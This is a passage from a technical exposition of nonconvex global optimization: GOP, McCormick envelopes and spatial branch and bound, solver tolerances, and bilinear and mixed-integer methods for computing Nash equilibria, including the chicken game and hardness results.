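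If the nonconvex terms are products like x₁y, the slopes are linear in y and the regions have flat boundaries. Other biconvex functions can produce curved boundaries and nonconvex regions. Zhang and colleagues met this problem when they used GOP to describe each biological sample as a mixture of a few subtypes. Their objective is the squared error between the data and the product xθ, where x holds the subtypes and θ the mixing proportions. Here the complicating block is x, and the slopes are quadratic in x.

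They therefore take a second tangent, in x, to make the boundaries flat. Zhang and colleagues state that the result is still a valid lower bound within each region, and in their tests on simulated data the bounds always enclosed the global optimum. However, the second tangent can destroy the convexity that makes the first one valid. Suppose there is a single sample with the value 2, there are two subtypes, and x is fixed at (1, 0). The best proportions are θ = (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. At x = (−1, 0), the resulting "lower bound" is 5, but θ = (0, 1) has a squared error of 4. A safer approach is to add variables until every nonconvex term is a product, as in the cubic example, although this creates more connected variables.

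### The cost of an iteration

With k connected variables, there are 2ᵏ combinations of bounds, and the original algorithm may have to solve a relaxed dual problem for each. Twenty connected variables give up to 1,048,576 problems per iteration. In a two-player game, every pure strategy of one player could add a connected variable, so even fairly small games would take a lot of computation.

Many of the combinations never occur. In the cubic, both slopes change sign at y = 2, so only two of the four combinations apply to more than a single point. In general, each connected variable contributes one boundary, and all the boundaries pass through Y. If there are d variables in y, then k flat boundaries through a common point make at most

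2 × [C(k − 1, 0) + C(k − 1, 1) + … + C(k − 1, d − 1)]

regions, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n. With k = 20 and d = 3, this is 382. With d = 10 it is 524,288, which is half of all the combinations. So listing only the regions that exist helps a great deal when y has few variables and very little when it has many.

Zhang and colleagues use this approach with KN connected variables, for K subtypes and N samples. Their small worked example has two subtypes, three samples and one measured feature. Its six connected variables give 64 combinations, but six lines through a point in the plane make at most 12 regions. Their program first removes trivial or duplicate boundaries. It then finds one region and crosses its boundaries to neighbouring regions until it has listed them all. Each relaxed dual problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

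The inventors of GOP reduced the computation in other ways during the 1990s. They added tests at each node to prune the tree and tighten the lower bounds. For example, if a slope keeps the same sign throughout a region, its variable needs only one of its two bounds there, which halves the number of combinations. They also wrote all the relaxed dual problems as one mixed-integer linear program, in which a yes-or-no variable chooses each bound. The solver can then discard many combinations without examining them one by one, though the worst case is still exponential. A third version branches differently and needs a number of subproblems that grows only linearly with k. Each iteration then takes much less computation, but the number of iterations can still be very large, as expected for an NP-hard class of problems.

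### The "remark" on GOP

*A remark on the GOP algorithm for global optimization* (Liu and Floudas, 1993) mainly extends the algorithm to smooth problems that are not biconvex. This works because adding a large enough multiple of x² to any twice continuously differentiable function makes it convex on a bounded set.

To use this in GOP, we can introduce a copy y of the variables and replace f(x) by

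f(x) + αx² − αxy, subject to x = y.

The two added terms cancel whenever x = y, so the solutions don't change. For a large enough α, the new objective is convex in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. For the cubic, α = 4.5 is enough. This leaves one connected variable instead of two, and a first iteration at y = 2 gives bounds of −20 and −6.5, compared with −15 and −12 before.

In *Convergence of the (GOP) algorithm for a large class of smooth optimization problems* (1995), Liu and Floudas proved that GOP converges for a large class of smooth problems. Their *Generalized primal-relaxed dual approach for global optimization* (1996) treats GOP as a special case of a broader algorithm, extends it to nonsmooth problems, and studies a version that uses penalties to improve efficiency. In *On the Liu–Floudas Convexification of Smooth Programs* (2005), Zlobec showed that adding a quadratic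 term can make a function convex even if it has only one continuous derivative, provided that the derivative changes at a limited rate. For example, x|x| has no second derivative at zero, but x|x| + x² is convex. Zlobec concludes that the method covers almost every smooth problem that occurs in practice.

This generality takes a lot of computation. Every variable that needs the quadratic term becomes a connected variable, because its product with its own copy appears in the objective. The boundary for xᵢ is yᵢ = Yᵢ, so with n such variables the boundaries cut the space into 2ⁿ boxes whenever Y lies strictly inside the allowed range. All of these regions exist, so listing them does not reduce the work. For a problem that is already biconvex, it is usually better to keep the original blocks and make the one with fewer connected variables the x block.

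## Branch and bound with convex envelopes, from 1983 to today's solvers

GOP needs multipliers from a primal problem before it can compute a lower bound, and each bound may then take up to 2ᵏ subproblems. An older method computes its lower bound for each region from a single convex problem. Al-Khayyal and Falk published it in *Jointly Constrained Biconvex Programming* (1983), for problems of the form

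minimise f(x) + x·y + g(y),

where f and g are convex and x·y = x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ. The point (x, y) has to lie in a convex set, which may link x and y, and in a box that gives every variable a lower and an upper limit. Any bilinear objective xᵀAy with a matrix A also fits this form, if we add new variables z = Ay and minimise x·z.

Only the products are nonconvex, so replacing each with a convex function that never exceeds it gives a convex relaxation of the problem.

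### The envelope of a product

Suppose that x is between a and b and that y is between c and d. Then x − a, b − x, y − c and d − y are all non-negative, and so is the product of any two of them. Multiplying out gives four inequalities:

| Product | Bound on xy |
|---|---|
| (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ cx + ay − ac |
| (b − x)(d − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ dx + by − bd |
| (b − x)(y − c) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ cx + by − bc |
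| (x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ dx + ay − ad |

These bounds form the McCormick envelope, named after Garth McCormick, who published his work on such relaxations in 1976. Liberti singles out this work among the early research because a computer could, in theory, carry out McCormick's transformations automatically.

The larger of the two lower bounds is the best possible convex one. The diagonal from (a, d) to (b, c) cuts the rectangle into two triangles, and on each triangle the larger lower bound is linear and equals xy at all three corners. A convex function lies on or below its chords, so one that never exceeds xy can't exceed this linear function anywhere in the triangle. The same argument with the other diagonal shows that the smaller of the two upper bounds is the best possible concave one.

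The error of the lower envelope is the smaller of (x − a)(y − c) and (b − x)(d − y). Let s = (x − a)/(b − a) and t = (y − c)/(d − c). The error is then the rectangle's area times the smaller of st and (1 − s)(1 − t). The smaller of two non-negative numbers is at most the square root of their product, which here is √(s(1 − s)) × √(t(1 − t)). Each factor is at most 1/2, so the error is at most a quarter of the area, with equality at the centre. Halving one side of the rectangle therefore halves the largest error, and halving both sides divides it by four.

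No two products in the sum x·y share a variable, so adding their envelopes gives the tightest convex lower bound for the sum over the box. If products share variables, the sum of their envelopes is still a valid lower bound but may not be the tightest.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts with the whole box and works as follows:

1. Solve the relaxation, in which the lower envelope replaces each product. Its minimum is a lower bound for the box.
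2. Evaluate the true objective at the relaxation's solution (x̄, ȳ). This point is feasible, because the relaxation changes only the objective, so its value is an upper bound.
3. Stop if the best value found is within δ of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes.
4. Otherwise, take the box with the lowest bound. Find the product i whose envelope is furthest below x̄ᵢȳᵢ, and split the box at x̄ᵢ and ȳᵢ into four.
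5. Apply steps 1 and 2 to each new box. Discard every box that has no feasible point or whose lower bound is at least the best value found. Then go back to step 3.

These methods are called spatial branch and bound because they divide a continuous space instead of a list of discrete choices.

We can try this on the two-variable example where alternate convex search failed. The problem is to minimise −x + xy − y subject to −6x + 8y ≤ 3, 3x − y ≤ 3, and x and y between 0 and 1.5. On the whole box, the lower envelope of xy is the larger of 0 and 1.5x + 1.5y − 2.25. The relaxation reaches its minimum of −1.5 at every feasible point with x + y = 1.5. If the solver returns (1.125, 0.375), the true objective there is −1.078, so the gap is 0.42.

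Splitting at this point gives four boxes. The two with y below 0.375 have a lower bound of −1.078, so the algorithm discards them. The upper right box has a bound of −1.125 and the upper left one −1.259. The algorithm next splits the upper left box at (0.643, 0.857). None of the four new bounds is below −1.078, so the algorithm discards the whole upper left box, which contains the worse of the problem's two local minima. The next two splits narrow down the upper right box.

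| Splits | Boxes left | Best value found | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.0781 | −1.5000 | 0.4219 |
| 1 | 2 | −1.0781 | −1.2589 | 0.1808 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.0781 | −1.1250 | 0.0469 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.0781 | −1.1016 | 0.0234 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.0833 | −1.0898 | 0.0066 |

The algorithm stops after four splits with δ = 0.01, but it would never stop with δ = 0. Once only the upper right box is left, each split halves the stretch of edge that contains the global minimum. This stretch initially runs from (1.125, 0.375) to (1.5, 1.5). The minimum is one ninth of the way along it, and repeated halving never lands exactly on that point.

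The original program had a further step for minima that, like this one, are not at a corner of the feasible set. As Al-Khayyal describes it, the program replaces the product terms with their linear approximation at the relaxation's solution and minimises the resulting function over the feasible part of the box. It then searches the line between the relaxation's solution and this new minimum for the point with the lowest true objective, and splits the box there. In the example, the relaxation's solution is (1.125, 0.375) and the new minimum is the corner (1.5, 1.5). The lowest point between them is (7/6, 1/2), the global minimum. If the algorithm splits there and then repeats the step in the upper left box, the gap is exactly zero after two splits.

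### Convergence

Suppose the algorithm never stopped. Each split produces only four boxes, so there would be an infinite sequence of boxes, each inside the one before. Some product i would determine the split infinitely often in this sequence. Each time, x̄ᵢ becomes an endpoint of the range of xᵢ in the next box. The ranges shrink towards a limit, so x̄ᵢ gets ever closer to an endpoint of its current range.

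The envelope equals the product along all four edges of the rectangle, so its error at (x̄ᵢ, ȳᵢ) approaches zero. The algorithm chose product i because it had the largest error, so the other products' errors also approach zero. The gap is at most the sum of these errors, so it eventually falls below any positive δ and the algorithm stops, which contradicts the assumption. The argument fails for δ = 0, and Al-Khayyal states that in general the algorithm "can only be guaranteed to converge in the limit".

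One exception is Al-Khayyal's example, the linear complementarity problem, where x and y are non-negative and −Mx + y = q. Its solutions are the points where x·y is zero, so the algorithm can discard any box with a positive lower bound. It can also discard one of the four boxes in each split, because xᵢ and yᵢ are both positive throughout that box. Al-Khayyal proved that the algorithm finishes after finitely many steps if the problem has a solution and every solution is a nondegenerate corner of the feasible set. Once the algorithm gets close enough to such a corner, the linear approximation leads to it exactly.

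Al-Khayyal also reported early tests. On the two problems that were also used to test a cutting-plane method, the algorithm took 6.7 and 12.7 seconds, while the cutting-plane method took 27.57 and 25.85 seconds on the same machine. A specialised enumeration method was faster on all seven problems that Al-Khayyal tried. The program ran out of memory beyond twenty variables.

Memory is no longer the main obstacle, but the worst case is still exponential. If there are n products and every side of a box has length w, the gap on that box is at most nw²/4. With ten products, variables between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.0001, this bound guarantees a gap of at most δ only when w is about 0.0063 or less. Cutting all twenty variables this finely would make about 10⁴⁴ boxes.

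### What current solvers add

The first paper to apply branch and bound to continuous problems appeared in 1969, but Liberti notes that computers were not powerful enough for it until the 1990s. The branch-and-reduce algorithm of Ryoo and Sahinidis, published in 1995, was the first method that could deal directly with general nonconvex problems, and it is the basis of the solver BARON. In *A novel algorithm for a broad class of nonconvex optimization problems*, Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues describe BARON as state of the art, along with SCIP, which Achterberg developed with an emphasis on integer problems.

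Gurobi, a commercial solver, began with linear and integer problems and now also handles nonconvex quadratic ones. According to its *Parameter Reference*, it translates these into bilinear form and applies spatial branching by default. In bilinear form, a new variable w replaces each product xy, and the equation w = xy becomes a constraint. The relaxation replaces this equation with the four McCormick inequalities. If the objective and the other constraints are linear, every relaxation is a linear program.

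**Bound tightening** shrinks a box without splitting it. Optimality-based bound tightening minimises and maximises each variable over the relaxation, while requiring the relaxed objective to be no worse than the best value found. In the two-variable example, the first point has a value of −1.078. Any better point must have x + y between 1.078 and 2.344, because outside this range even the relaxed objective is higher than −1.078. Combined with the two linear constraints, this limits x to between 0.402 and 1.336 and y to between 0.059 and 1.219. The area of the box falls from 2.25 to 1.08, so the largest error of the envelope falls by more than half. Tightening each variable's bounds requires solving two extra optimisation problems, and Gurobi's automatic setting uses the technique only moderately.

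**Cuts** are extra inequalities that every feasible point satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. They help most when products share variables. Consider

x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ − x₂y₂,

where all four variables are between 0 and 1. When all of them equal 1/2, the separate envelopes give a lower bound of −1/2. But this expression is never below x₁ + y₁ − 1, which is 0 at that point. To check this, note that the difference between the two is linear in each variable, so it is lowest at a corner of the box, and it is non-negative at all sixteen corners. Adding this inequality therefore raises the bound at that point from −1/2 to 0. It belongs to a family that describes the Boolean quadric polytope, and Gurobi can generate cuts from this family automatically. Another way to find cuts is to multiply pairs of the problem's own linear constraints and replace the resulting products with new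 variables. The McCormick inequalities are the simplest case, in which both constraints are limits on single variables.

**Local search** improves the upper bound. Gurobi runs a nonlinear solver by default to find feasible points of nonconvex quadratic problems. According to its documentation, this sometimes takes a long time and finds nothing. A good point found early lets the solver discard more boxes and tighten the remaining ones further.

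Solvers also differ in **how they split boxes**. In its slides, Gurobi (2020) explains that most solvers first branch on integer variables that have fractional values in the relaxation's solution. If there are none, they choose a continuous variable from a product whose equation w = xy the solution violates. Each split makes the rectangle smaller, so the solver needs new McCormick inequalities. It can change the old ones, or keep them and add the tighter ones. Adding them lets the simplex method continue from its previous solution, but fills the linear program with redundant constraints.

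Bertsimas and colleagues multiply convex constraints as well as linear ones, and can split the search space along directions that combine several variables. They compared their method with BARON and SCIP on three kinds of convex maximisation problem, quadratic problems with quadratic constraints, and a problem of choosing dike heights. Their method solved more instances to global optimality than either solver and was faster on most of the large ones, while BARON was generally faster on the smaller ones. On the quadratic problems, their method took about as long as the commercial solver CPLEX. They ran these tests themselves, on the kinds of problem they designed the method for, so the results may not carry over to equilibrium problems.

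### What "optimal" and "infeasible" mean

Gurobi reports a solution as optimal once the gap is below either a relative or an absolute limit. Gurobi's documentation gives the relative limit as 0.0001 times the absolute value of the best objective found (*MIPGap*) and the absolute limit as 10⁻¹⁰ (*MIPGapAbs*). In the two-variable example, where the minimum is about −1.083, a solution reported as optimal can therefore have a gap of at most about 0.00011.

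The relative limit helps little when the minimum is zero, as it is at an equilibrium. If the lower bound is 0 and the best value found is positive, the relative gap is 100%, however small that value is. If the best value is exactly 0 and the lower bound is slightly negative, Gurobi's *MIPGap* rules make the relative gap infinite. The solver then has to meet the absolute limit of 10⁻¹⁰, which is far stricter than its tolerances for constraints.

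Setting a target value often makes more sense. When the aim is to find one equilibrium, Gurobi can stop as soon as it finds a feasible point whose objective value is at or below the target. It can also stop once the lower bound reaches a chosen value, which is enough to prove that no point does better. The documentation advises leaving a small margin in both cases, because rounding can otherwise prevent the solver from stopping.

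Solvers also apply tolerances to feasibility. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default accepts a constraint a·x ≤ b if the left side exceeds b by no more than 10⁻⁶. Integer variables may differ from an integer by up to 10⁻⁵. These tolerances are absolute, so their effect depends on the units of the problem. Suppose we minimise x subject to x ≥ 10⁶y and y between 0 and 10. The true minimum is 0, but the point y = −10⁻⁶, x = −1 satisfies the constraints within tolerance. The solver does not specifically search for such points, but if it returns this one, the objective is off by 1 even with a reported gap of zero. Measuring y in units a thousand times smaller reduces the possible error to 0.001.

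The same documentation shows how much harm bad scaling can do, using a linear program with 2,172 variables and an optimal value of about −4,497. Randomly changing the units of the variables doesn't change the problem mathematically. When the units change by factors of up to 1,000, Gurobi still finds the optimum. With factors of up to 10⁷, it reports the correct value but warns that the solution violates a constraint by 839,220. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stops almost at once and reports that the model is infeasible or unbounded.

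A solver can also accept a problem that has no solution. No number satisfies both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰, but x = 0 satisfies both within the tolerance, so Gurobi may report this problem as either feasible or infeasible. The equation x + 10⁸y = −1 has no solution with non-negative x and y. The solver reports infeasibility if it sets y to zero and gets x = −1, but if it sets x to zero, it gets y = −10⁻⁸, which is within the tolerance. For doubtful cases, Gurobi recommends reducing the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ and solving again, or finding the smallest change to the constraints that would make the problem feasible.

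### Complete and rigorous methods

A user can check the solution to a linear program by computing how far it and its multipliers violate their constraints. Nonconvex problems have no such simple check. Branch and bound would prove optimality in exact arithmetic, but solvers round their numbers. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* acknowledges that for nonconvex problems the company is "unable to provide a mathematical proof that the solution returned is truly optimal".

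Neumaier (2004), in *Complete search in continuous global optimization and constraint satisfaction*, classifies methods by how much they guarantee:

| Class | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | None: the search may get stuck at a local minimum | Alternate convex search from one start |
| Asymptotically complete | Finds the global minimum if it runs forever, but cannot tell when it has done so | Endless random sampling |
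| Complete | In exact arithmetic, finds an approximate global minimum in finite time and proves that it is within the tolerance | GOP; Al-Khayyal and Falk's algorithm with δ > 0 |
| Rigorous | The same despite rounding errors, except in nearly degenerate cases | Branch and bound with safely rounded bounds |

Spatial branch and bound in ordinary floating-point arithmetic is complete in design but not rigorous. A lower bound can be made rigorous without solving the relaxation exactly. In the first relaxation of the two-variable example, w stands for xy, and the objective is w − x − y. The relaxation requires w ≥ 0 and w ≥ 1.5(x + y) − 2.25. Adding 1/3 of the first inequality to 2/3 of the second gives w ≥ x + y − 1.5, so the objective is at least −1.5. These weights are the multipliers a linear programming solver returns with its solution.

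Suppose rounding turns the weights into 0.333 and 0.667. The same addition gives w ≥ 1.0005(x + y) − 1.50075. Since x + y is never negative, the objective is at least −1.50075, which is a slightly weaker but still valid bound. Any non-negative weights that add up to one would give a valid bound here, so the solver's errors can only loosen it. Only this last calculation has to be safe, and a program can ensure that by rounding every step of it downwards.

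The same approach can prove that a region contains no solution. For the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰, combining the two inequalities with equal weights gives 0 ≥ 10⁻¹⁰. This is false, so no x satisfies both, even if a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ reports one.

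## Two-player games as a bilinear program

Expected payoffs in a two-player game are bilinear, so spatial branch and bound applies directly. In *Two-person nonzero-sum games and quadratic programming* (1964), Mangasarian and Stone showed that a profile is an equilibrium exactly when it solves a suitable quadratic program with linear constraints, whose optimal value is zero.

### Deriving the program

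Let the matrix A hold the first player's payoffs and B the second's, with a row for each of the first player's pure strategies and a column for each of the second's. If the players use the mixed strategies x and y, their expected payoffs are xᵀAy and xᵀBy. Each entry of Ay is what the first player would get from one pure strategy against y, and each entry of Bᵀx is what the second would get from one pure strategy against x. The program, written here as a minimisation, is

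minimise v₁ + v₂ − xᵀ(A + B)y

subject to Ay ≤ v₁ and Bᵀx ≤ v₂ in every component, where x and y are probability vectors.

The objective rises with v₁, so the best v₁ is the smallest one allowed, which is the largest entry of Ay. This is the first player's best-response payoff. The same holds for v₂ and the second player, so at the best v₁ and v₂ the objective equals

(max Ay − xᵀAy) + (max Bᵀx − xᵀBy).

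The first bracket is the first player's regret and the second bracket is the second player's. Neither regret can be negative, so their sum is zero only when both are zero, which means the profile is an equilibrium. For the same reason, neither regret can exceed the objective value.

All the constraints are linear, and if we group x with v₂ and y with v₁, none of them links the two blocks. When one block is fixed, optimising over the other is a linear program, which has a solution at a corner of its feasible set. Some pair of corners is therefore a global optimum.

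In a zero-sum game, B = −A, so the products cancel and the problem is a linear program. More generally, if A + B is a sum of k matrices of the form abᵀ, the objective contains only k products (aᵀx)(bᵀy), however many strategies the players have. Suppose k = 1 and aᵀx and bᵀy each range over an interval of length 1. Cutting the range of aᵀx into 250 equal pieces then leaves an envelope error of at most 0.001 on each piece, so 250 linear programs are enough for δ = 0.001. The number of pieces grows exponentially with k, and in most games k is close to the number of strategies.

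### A coordination game

Suppose that each player has two actions, and that both get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Then A and B are both the identity matrix. Let s and t be the probabilities with which the first and second player choose the first action. The objective is

v₁ + v₂ + 2s + 2t − 4st − 2,

where v₁ is at least t and 1 − t, and v₂ is at least s and 1 − s. The equilibria are s = t = 0, s = t = 1/2 and s = t = 1.

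The product st has a negative coefficient, so a lower bound on the objective requires an upper bound on st. On the whole square, the McCormick inequalities bound st above by the smaller of s and t. Substituting this bound for st turns the objective into v₁ + v₂ + 2|s − t| − 2. Both v₁ and v₂ are at least 1/2, so the minimum is −1, at s = t = 1/2.

If we halve the range of s, the upper bound on st in the left half becomes the smaller of s and t/2, and the minimum of the relaxed objective rises to −1/4. Halving the range of t as well gives four boxes. The relaxed objective equals |s − t| where s and t are both at most 1/2, and is at least t − s where s is at most 1/2 and t is at least 1/2. Both expressions are nonnegative in their boxes, and the other two boxes follow by symmetry.

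| Box | Lower bound | A solution of the relaxation | True objective there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −1 | s = 1/2, t = 1/2 | 0 |
| s ≤ 1/2 | −1/4 | s = 1/4, t = 1/2 | 1/4 |
| s ≥ 1/2 | −1/4 | s = 3/4, t = 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Each of the four quarters | 0 | s = 1/2, t = 1/2 | 0 |

The complete tree has seven boxes, but the solution of the first relaxation is already an equilibrium. A user who knows from Nash's theorem that the minimum is zero can stop there. Otherwise, the solver has to process the other six boxes to prove that no lower value exists.

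The user can pass this information to the solver by setting a target value of zero, as described for Gurobi. Constraining the relaxed objective to be at least zero instead would close the gap in the first box, but the relaxation would then have many solutions, most of which are not equilibria. One is s = t = 0.3, where the true objective is 0.24.

The first relaxation does not always find an equilibrium. In Nash's example from the first section, it gives a lower bound of −3.125 at p = q = 3/8, where the true objective is 0.625. But one step of alternate convex search from that point, with q fixed, moves p to 1/4 and reaches the mixed equilibrium exactly.

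### A local minimum in an easy game

Local search can fail on this program even when the game is trivial. Suppose each player gets 3 if both choose the first action, 1 for choosing it alone, and 0 for choosing the second action. The first action is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose it. At the best v₁ and v₂, the objective is

2 + s + t − 4st.

At s = t = 0, where both players choose the second action, each has a regret of 1 and the objective is 2. If the first player switches to the better action, that player's regret falls to 0, but the second player's rises from 1 to 3, so the objective rises to 3. The point is a local minimum, and alternate convex search ends there whenever it starts with t below 1/4.

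Branch and bound solves this problem without splitting the initial box. Replacing st with the smaller of s and t gives a relaxed objective whose minimum is 0, at s = t = 1. This point is the equilibrium, and the bound proves that it is optimal without using Nash's theorem.

### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

Lemke and Howson's 1964 method finds one equilibrium of a two-player game without computing bounds. In an equilibrium, every pure strategy is either unused or a best response. The method exempts one pure strategy from this condition and moves from corner to corner of the two feasible sets, keeping the condition true for all the other strategies, until the exempted strategy also satisfies it.

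Matching pennies is a small example. Each of two players chooses heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. If we exempt the first player's heads, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. The first player starts with heads.
2. The second player's best response is tails, so the second player starts with tails.
3. Against tails, the first player does better with tails. The first player shifts probability from heads to tails until the second player is indifferent, which happens at 1/2.
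4. The second player can now use heads as well, and shifts probability towards it until heads is also a best response for the first player. This happens at 1/2, and the profile is an equilibrium.

Unless the game is degenerate, the path can continue in exactly one way at each corner, so it must end for the same reason as in End-of-Line. Von Stengel's (2002) survey of methods for computing equilibria covers this geometric version.

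Lemke's *Bimatrix Equilibrium Points and Mathematical Programming* (1965) points out that such a path does not have to reduce any objective function. If we exempt the first player's second action in the game with the local minimum, the path goes through the profile where the first player chooses the second action and the second player chooses the first action. The sum of regrets there is 3, higher than at the local minimum, but the next corner is the equilibrium.

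The path can be very long. Conitzer and Sandholm note in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that the algorithm takes exponential time on some games, which is consistent with the problem being PPAD-complete. Still, a user who wants any one equilibrium of a two-player game usually has little reason to run a global solver.

### Choosing the best equilibrium

Global optimisation is more useful when some equilibria are better than others. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs could be:

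| | swerve | straight |
|---|---|---|
| **swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, each with a total payoff of 9. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, and the total payoff is 28/3 (about 9.33), the highest of the three. The Lemke–Howson algorithm can start by exempting any of the four pure strategies, but all four paths lead to a pure equilibrium.

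To search for the best equilibrium, we can turn the objective of Mangasarian and Stone's program into a constraint:

maximise v₁ + v₂

subject to v₁ + v₂ ≤ xᵀ(A + B)y and the earlier constraints.

The new constraint forces the sum of regrets to be zero, so v₁ and v₂ are the players' equilibrium payoffs. The objective is now linear, and only the new constraint is nonconvex. The best value is not known in advance, so the solver has to prove a bound on it. Since we are maximising the total payoff, the relaxation gives an upper bound.

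In chicken, let s and t be the two players' probabilities of swerving. The right side of the new constraint is 9s + 9t − 6st. On the whole square, the McCormick inequalities give st ≥ 0 and st ≥ s + t − 1, so the relaxation has an upper bound of 10.5, attained for instance at s = t = 3/4. If the solver has found the mixed equilibrium and splits the square into four boxes at s = t = 2/3, the upper bound in every box is 28/3, which proves that no equilibrium has a higher total payoff.

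The first bound of 10.5 is also the total payoff of the best correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only their own action, and neither player can gain by disobeying. In chicken, the mediator can tell both drivers to swerve with probability 1/2, and tell only the first or only the second to swerve with probability 1/4 each. A driver who is told to swerve knows the other driver will swerve with probability 2/3, so swerving and going straight both have an expected payoff of 14/3.

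Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws the two actions independently. The best correlated equilibrium is therefore at least as good as the best Nash equilibrium. It is also much easier to find, because the probabilities of the action pairs only have to satisfy linear inequalities.

Ahmadi and Zhang (2017), in *Semidefinite Programming and Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, build a tighter relaxation from the same inequalities. They replace each product xᵢyⱼ with a variable Pᵢⱼ and require the rows of P to sum to x and the columns to y. These constraints imply the McCormick inequalities. For example, in a game with two actions each, where s and t are the probabilities that the players choose their first actions, P₂₂ = 1 − s − t + P₁₁. Since P₂₂ cannot be negative, P₁₁ is at least s + t − 1.

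Ahmadi and Zhang then add the inequalities for correlated equilibria and a semidefinite condition, which requires a matrix of variables to have no negative eigenvalues. The resulting problem is convex. They prove that without the extra inequalities, their basic relaxation rules out no pair of strategies. With them, the relaxation can certify an upper bound on the total payoff of every Nash equilibrium, or certify that every equilibrium uses at least one strategy from a given set.

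### Why the best equilibrium is hard to find

Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that several questions about the equilibria of a two-player game are NP-complete:

- Is there an equilibrium in which every player gets at least r?
- Is there one that uses only certain strategies?
- Is there one that uses all of certain strategies?
- Is there one in which each player uses at least r strategies?

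The same questions can be answered in polynomial time for correlated equilibria. One exception is whether there is an equilibrium in which each player uses at most k strategies. This question is NP-hard for both Nash and correlated equilibria, even in zero-sum games.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that even getting close to the best total payoff is hard. They start from the problem of deciding whether some assignment of n true-or-false variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where a clause is a condition such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". They translate the formula into a game in which each player names a variable, a literal (a statement that a variable is true or that it is false), a clause, or a fallback option f.

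If an assignment satisfies the formula, there is an equilibrium in which both players pick uniformly among its n true literals, and each gets n − 1. Suppose one player follows this strategy for some assignment and the other names a clause. The player who names the clause gets n if the first player's literal is outside it and 0 if the literal is inside it. If the assignment satisfies the clause, at least one of the n literals is inside it, so naming it gives at most n − 1 on average, which is no improvement. If the assignment violates the clause, naming it always gives n, so the profile is not an equilibrium. Players can also name a variable, which similarly forces them to give every variable the same weight.

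The only other equilibrium is for both players to choose f, and the payoff for this can be any small positive number. The best equilibrium therefore has a total payoff of 2n − 2 if the formula has a solution, and almost nothing if it does not. An algorithm that always came within some fixed factor of the best total could tell these cases apart, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any such factor. The result is about finding exact equilibria, which Conitzer and Sandholm distinguish from finding a profile with small regret.

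The result also limits how tight the bounds from relaxations can be. A linear program computes the total payoff of the best correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, and this payoff is an upper bound on that of the best Nash equilibrium. If the bound were always within a known factor of the best Nash payoff, we could use it to decide whether the formula has a solution. So unless P = NP, for any factor there is a game with non-negative payoffs whose bound is too high by more than that factor. The bound in chicken is only 12.5% too high, but in general a solver may have to split the strategy space many times to close the gap.

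### Mixed-integer formulations

In 2005, Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer introduced the first mixed-integer programs for finding Nash equilibria. These avoid products altogether by using a yes-or-no variable for each pure strategy. For the first player's strategy i, the constraints are

xᵢ ≤ 1 − bᵢ and v₁ − (Ay)ᵢ ≤ Ubᵢ,

where bᵢ is 0 or 1 and U is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs. If bᵢ is 1, the strategy has probability zero. If bᵢ is 0, the player may use it, but it must be a best response. With the same constraints for the second player, the feasible points are exactly the equilibria.

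Once all the yes-or-no variables are fixed, only a linear program remains. In exact arithmetic, the search therefore ends after finitely many steps without any tolerance δ, although m + n strategies give up to 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ combinations. The method's weakness is its relaxation, which lets bᵢ be a fraction. If we maximise v₁ + v₂ in chicken and limit both to the highest payoff of 7, the first upper bound is 14. This is looser than both the 10.5 from the McCormick inequalities and the highest total in the payoff table, 12.

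Sandholm and colleagues tested four formulations. The one above, which has no objective function, was the fastest by a clear margin. The others moved some of the equilibrium conditions into the objective as penalties, which lets a solver stop early and still return an ε-equilibrium with a proven bound on ε.

Sandholm and colleagues also compared their mixed-integer method with the Lemke–Howson algorithm and with a search by Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, which guesses which strategies the players use, starting with small sets. On games from GAMUT, a standard collection of game generators, the mixed-integer method was faster than Lemke–Howson but slower than the guessing search. They argued that tests should also include games whose equilibria all use a medium number of strategies. On these games, their method was far faster than the guessing search but slower than Lemke–Howson.

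Later results on random games support their concern about the choice of test games. According to Černý and colleagues, two-player games with random Gaussian or uniform payoffs very probably have an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions. A search that starts with small sets of actions finds such an equilibrium quickly, however many actions the game has.

The mixed-integer method did best at finding the optimal equilibrium. The older algorithms can also find it by enumerating all the equilibria, but they were orders of magnitude slower in the 2005 tests. Sandholm and colleagues also found that adding an objective, such as maximising the total payoff, could speed up the solver even when any equilibrium would do. Černý and colleagues tried this again twenty years later on games with more players. Adding an objective helped on random games but had no consistent effect on the more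 structured games in their main tests.

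## A biconvex program for any number of players

The bilinear program works only for two players. For larger games, the program of Yaji and Bhatnagar contains every player's mixed strategy and a probability for every combination of actions. Expected payoffs are linear in these joint probabilities for any number of players. A penalty in the objective makes the joint probabilities agree with the strategies.

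### Coarse correlated equilibria

An action profile is a choice of one action for every player. A joint distribution p assigns a probability p(a) to each action profile a. If the players choose independently, p(a) is the product of their individual probabilities, but a mediator could also draw the profile from a distribution that doesn't factor in this way.

Suppose that each player has to decide before the draw whether to follow the mediator or to commit to one fixed action. The distribution p is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing while the others follow:

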